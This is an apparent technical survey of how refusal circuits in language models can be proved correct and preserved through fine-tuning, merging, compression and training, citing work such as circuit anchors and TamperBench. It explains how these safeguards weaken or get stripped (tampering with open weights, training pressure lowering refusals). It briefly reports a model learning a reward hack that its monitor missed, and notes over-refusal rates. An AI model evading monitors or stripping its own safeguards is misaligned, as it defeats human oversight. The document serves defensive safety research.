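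These proofs also bound average accuracy. A lower bound of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, and the proof does not identify which inputs produce them. A safety property that must hold on every input needs a bound of 100%, or a separate proof that the errors are harmless.

Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of unexplained errors as the main obstacle to going further. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. After 20 layers, the proof has to allow for an error of about 10,500, even if the real error stays tiny. If no layer could amplify errors, the total would be 0.2.

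Later work has tried to automate the proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. The paper describes how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model, so nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. On language models trained on simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the complete model.

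### The largest models with a proof

How large a language model can be and still have a proved property depends on what the proof covers.

| What is proved | Over which inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 95% at finding the largest number | All 16.8 million, on average | A transformer with about 8,300 weights |
| How far an MLP layer can amplify a small change | Limited regions of inputs | Selected layers of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights |
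| The probability that an answer breaks a rule | One prompt, all possible answers | Potentially any model that engineers can run |

The TinyLlama result comes from *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies a transformer block by block and combines the blocks' errors using a computer-checked theorem. But the theorem requires a limit on how much each block amplifies errors. For real language models, *BlockCert* assumes part of this limit and measures the rest on recorded inputs, and it explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

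*BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, targets the last row. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so a program can follow the most likely answers and add up their probabilities. If the answers checked so far have a total probability of 97%, including 1% for answers that break the rule, the true probability of a violation is between 1% and 4%, depending on the unchecked 3%. This bound is certain, and computing it doesn't require understanding any weights. But it applies to only one prompt, so changing a single word means starting again.

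Nobody appears to have proved a nontrivial safety property of a general-purpose language model's own weights over all prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, so checking them all is impossible, and circuits have not yet provided an alternative. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that proves a circuit agrees with its model over a continuous region of inputs, even when activations outside the circuit vary within limits. This is a much stronger test of sufficiency than holding those activations at their average, but it too works only on small models.

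A self-correcting layer like the one for aircraft advisories does come with a proof for a network of any size.

### The circuit and the rest of the model

Proving something about an inserted circuit is much easier than proving something about the model that contains it. Sah's results about gates that work at any signal size and the range calculation for ReLU(x − a) are both proofs about the circuit. To turn the range calculation into a proof that the model refuses, an engineer also needs a limit on how strongly the rest of the network can push towards compliance.

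That limit is available if the circuit acts late enough. Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, normalisation scales the residual stream to a fixed length, which is √2,560 (about 50.6) for a stream with 2,560 dimensions. If each token's scoring vector has length 1 once the normalisation weights are included, every score lies between −50.6 and 50.6, whatever the prompt. A circuit that adds more than 101.2 to the score of a refusal's first token therefore always gives that token the highest score. Since the gate's output is at least 0.7 over the range in the earlier example, multiplying it by 145 is enough.

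This would be a proof about the whole model, and no jailbreak could break it while x stayed above 0.8 and a stayed below 0.1. The proof would cover only the first token, so the circuit would have to control the rest of the refusal in the same way. With such a large multiplier, the gate would also need a threshold to block weak false signals.

The proof also takes x as given. When a formula on the tokens defines the condition, as with a fixed password, an engineer can also compile x and try to prove that step. For exploits, the evidence for x still comes from test prompts and the attacks people have tried.

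## Keeping the circuit through later changes to the model

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, and developers keep changing the weights. They fine-tune a model for a customer, merge it with another version or compress it to save memory. Any of these changes can break a refusal circuit that passed every test. The circuit also faces two threats that actively work against it.

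| Threat | What works against the circuit | Protection it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning, merging and compression | Nothing; any damage is accidental | Stable inputs, weights and effects, and new tests after each change |
| Training that rewards getting around the circuit | The training signal | Fixed weights along the whole path from request to refusal, or rewards for refusing |
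| Deliberate removal | A person who can change any weight | Control over who holds the weights, or a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge |

### Why freezing the weights is not enough

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, according to several studies cited in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Freezing the circuit's weights keeps those weights from changing, but fine-tuning the rest of the model can still change the circuit's inputs and how later layers use its output.

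In the running example, with s = −4 and c = 10, the model refuses an unauthorised request. Fine-tuning can make it comply without changing any weight in the gate. Suppose fine-tuning changes the layers before the gate, so that the request gives x = 0.3 instead of 1. The gate then adds only 3, the total is −1, and the model complies. The model also complies if x stays at 1 but fine-tuning elsewhere lowers s far enough, as a jailbreak can.

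In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of a model's weights were critical to safety, but that freezing those weights did not stop further training from removing the model's refusals.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) measured how much freezing weights helps. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned to refuse, then sent it harmful requests directly and through three kinds of jailbreak. With nothing frozen, the model failed to refuse 53.8% of the time. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half of all weights reduced it to 18.4%.

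Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety information being spread over many weights. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, and harmful requests always produce x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the layer outputs 1. If an engineer freezes only w₁, fine-tuning can lower w₂ to 0.1 and reduce that output to 0.7. Freezing the sum w₁ + w₂ instead would keep it at 1, while still letting fine-tuning change the response to other inputs, for example by moving the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

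Their method, WSR-Tune, applies this idea to whole layers. It finds the main directions of each layer's inputs when the model refuses harmful requests, rewrites the weights in terms of those directions and freezes the most important coefficients. Freezing 10% of the coefficients reduced the failure rate to 14.7%, which was lower than the rate after freezing half of the ordinary weights.

The table compares four ways of fine-tuning two other models on mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse, then its score on a mathematics test. The two models were given different tests.

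| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 9.3 / 12.1 |
| Safety neurons frozen | 27.2 / 39.0 | 54.4 / 13.6 |
| Refusal examples mixed in | 13.6 / 38.4 | 6.2 / 14.0 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 5.6 / 13.7 |

Freezing safety neurons did worse than no protection, both on this model and on the four others Kim and colleagues tested. Each method had its own learning rate, so part of the gap may come from how strongly each one trained the model.

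The new coordinates may matter less than the paper suggests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing well-chosen weights in the original coordinates reduced failures from 20.8% to 9.2%, about five-sixths of WSR-Tune's improvement. Freezing 1% of the new coefficients worked about as well as freezing 10%, so either very few of the coefficients matter, or part of the benefit comes from training in the new coordinates rather than from freezing.

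Another approach protects a "safety subspace". SafeLoRA, for example, subtracts a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and confines later updates to the directions of that difference if they point too far away from it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*) found in five models that such directions are not specific to safety. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along these directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and harmed mathematical ability less.

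### Anchoring the circuit's activity

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, let the weights change but penalise changes in what the circuit does. Their method has four steps:

1. They use transcoders to describe the model's MLP layers as interpretable features.
2. They run 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and score each feature by its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of refusing. A feature with activation 2 and gradient 0.3 scores 0.6. The features that score highly in all three collections form the safety circuit, which contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.
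3. They record the circuit's activations on a set of reference prompts before training.
4. During training, they add a penalty for moving away from those activations.

In its simplest form, the penalty on a feature is

(f − f₀)² / 2σ²

where f₀ is the recorded activation, f is the current one and σ is a constant. If σ = 1, a drop from 2 to 1.5 costs 0.125 and a drop from 2 to 1 costs 0.5. The penalty's gradient also reaches the layers before the circuit, so it resists the kind of change that lowered x to 0.3 in the example above.

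To check that the circuit matters, Liu and colleagues switched off its features in a small Llama model. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Switching off the same number of random features changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

They then trained three models to reason better on problems the models had generated themselves. After 500 steps without protection, refusal rates had fallen from 96–99% to 70–75%. With the anchor, refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as the unprotected ones. In a 5,000-step run on Gemma-2-2B, the anchored model refused 95.8% of harmful requests and scored 45.4% on reasoning, while the unprotected model refused 61.2% and scored 45.8%. Penalising unsafe answers with a separate reward model preserved less safety and slowed learning.

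These are the best results so far for keeping an identified circuit through training, but the model also refuses some harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report over-refusal of "below 18%" on ordinary requests, which could mean one in six. The paper also gives two values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8. The larger is more plausible, because a strength of 0.5 kept refusals at only about 90% in one of their tests.

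The final tests used direct requests, which can miss damage. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, a fine-tuned model refused every direct request but failed 46% of the time under one kind of jailbreak.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the penalty stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. Their experiments are better evidence than this theorem, because the proof treats that probability as a fixed function of the circuit's activations. Other components also affect refusal, since the model still refused nearly half of harmful requests with the circuit switched off. Training can also change how later layers use the circuit's output.

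A developer can also repair the circuit after fine-tuning. *NeST* (2026) groups safety neurons that behave alike and trains one shared update per group on safety examples, leaving the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. This lets the neurons adapt to shifted inputs, which freezing them prevents.

### Merging and compression

Merging usually averages the weights of two models. If only one of them has the gate from the running example, averaging halves the gate's input weights and its output weight c. The gate's output for an unauthorised request falls from 1 to 0.5 and c falls from 10 to 5, so the push towards refusal drops from 10 to 2.5. That is too little to overcome s = −4, so the model complies. The developer would have to copy the circuit back at full strength and test it again.

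Developers also use merging to restore refusals, as *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes, but the results vary. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, adding back weight changes that represent safety training halved failures on Llama-2-7B-Chat but had no effect on the 13-billion-weight version.

Compression often stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take about 255 evenly spaced values, and a 4-bit weight about 15. When Sah rounded the weights of a compiled arithmetic circuit this way, the circuit broke. An intermediate value that can be as large as 81 was wrong by 37.4 at 8 bits. At 4 bits it was wrong by 81, as if the circuit had output zero.

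The groups of neurons that cancel normalisation cause this failure. Their weights grow by a factor of about 1.73 from one neuron to the next. If one 8-bit scale covers a group whose largest weight is 127, weights are rounded to whole numbers, so every weight below 0.5 becomes zero and only the eleven largest remain. At 4 bits, only five remain. The lost neurons are the ones that handle strong signals, so the circuit fails when normalisation makes its signals large.

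Smaller errors can also cause wrong answers when a circuit relies on exact thresholds. To carry correctly in a multiplication, the circuit has to distinguish a column total of 49 from one of 50, so an error of 0.5 can change the answer. Even 16-bit arithmetic occasionally produces a larger error than this. At 16 bits, Granite's circuit computed 4262 × 59 as 251448 instead of 251458, but it got the right answer at 32 bits.

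A learned circuit usually tolerates rounding better, because its signal often comes from many neurons whose errors partly cancel. If 100 neurons each contribute 0.01 with a random error of 10%, the total is off by only about 1%. The circuit also rarely needs an exact total, since it only has to make one answer more likely than another. But Ponkshe and colleagues cite evidence that pruning, a form of compression that deletes weights, can degrade learned safety.

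Sah keeps the circuit at 32 bits and compresses only the original model. Qwen's arithmetic accuracy then stayed at 100% and Granite's at 97.2%, whether the rest of the model used 8 or 4 bits. The circuit holds less than 0.06% of the weights, so the extra precision takes little memory. Some software settings that speed up arithmetic must still be turned off, because they break the guarantee that an inactive circuit outputs exactly zero.

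A refusal gate stored this way would still compute its rule, but its input x could be worse if it came from the compressed part. At 4 bits, Granite's score on science questions fell from 75.5% to 65.0%, while its arithmetic did not change.

### Training that rewards a way around the circuit

The training in Liu and colleagues' experiments ignored safety but did not reward the models for defeating the circuit, as other training might. For example, a developer might train an agent on security tasks and reward it only for finishing them. The agent would then lose reward whenever it refused, so training would favour any change that made refusals rarer. An anchor could hold g at 1, but s could still change, and once training pushed s below −10, the model would comply even though its circuit was intact.

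Nobody appears to have tested a refusal circuit under this kind of pressure. The closest evidence is from Ward and colleagues' reward hacking experiments, in which a model penalised for one detectable trick learned another that the monitor missed. An anchor also penalises only a limited set of signals, so it could fail in the same way.

A circuit that acts just before the output is easier to defend, because the final normalisation limits how strongly the rest of the model can oppose it. The developer would have to freeze the final normalisation weights and the vectors that score tokens, or training could change that limit. The developer would also have to freeze the weights that compute x. A compiled detector with its own dimensions in the residual stream could meet this last requirement, but only if the developer also froze the zero weights that separate it from the rest of the model, since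 ordinary fine-tuning would update them like any other weight.

A simpler protection is to include unauthorised requests in the training and reward the model for refusing them. This opposes the pressure directly, though only on requests similar to the ones included.

### Removal by someone who holds the weights

A person with the model file can change any weight, including frozen ones. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive such changes. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024.

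In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted tampering as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a badly damaged model gives little help. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

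TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Answers in the wrong format accounted for only 8 points of that loss. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly lowered the average harmfulness of one and had no effect on the other two. RSN-Tune comes closest to defending a circuit because it protects safety neurons, but it left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two instruction-tuned models.

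Defences did better against a much weaker form of tampering. With tuned settings, a method called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. No tuned defence kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength tampering. Current methods can therefore make removal harder, but they do not prevent it.

Filtering the pretraining data has produced more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, so no common test compares the two approaches. Filtering adds no circuit that could be disabled. Like deleting a module, it works better for specialised knowledge than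 for software exploits.

### Whether a legible circuit is easier to disable

The features that make a circuit easy to check, such as having few neurons in a known place, also make it easy to find and disable. Sah recommends structural audits to catch harmful circuits hidden in published models by checking for signs such as matrices of unexpected size. The same audit would reveal a compiled refusal circuit.

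Making refusal easier to inspect may sacrifice little protection against tampering in practice, though, because ordinary refusal training provides so little to begin with. None of the models in *TamperBench* had a circuit designed for easy inspection, and tampering succeeded on all of them.

Access control protects a legible circuit better than obscurity does. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can publish how the circuit works without letting anyone edit it. It can also anchor or repair the circuit whenever a customer fine-tunes the model through its service. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control, so they do not help once a developer has released the weights.

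Engineers could also try to entangle refusal with useful abilities, so that removing one damages the other. Ponkshe and colleagues studied directions that served both, which gives this idea some plausibility. Their experiments show that safety is hard to *protect* without losing ability, but not that it is hard to remove without losing ability. The models in *TamperBench* lost at most a tenth of their general score, and removing the refusal components in *SafeSeek* also reduced general knowledge only a little.

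With stronger entanglement, removing the circuit might damage the model's other abilities more, but someone with the weights could retrain what was lost. Stronger entanglement would also make the circuit harder to inspect, which defeats much of the purpose of building one. For specialised hazards, a developer could instead use a legible circuit in the model it hosts and delete the module or experts that hold the hazardous knowledge from any version whose weights it releases.
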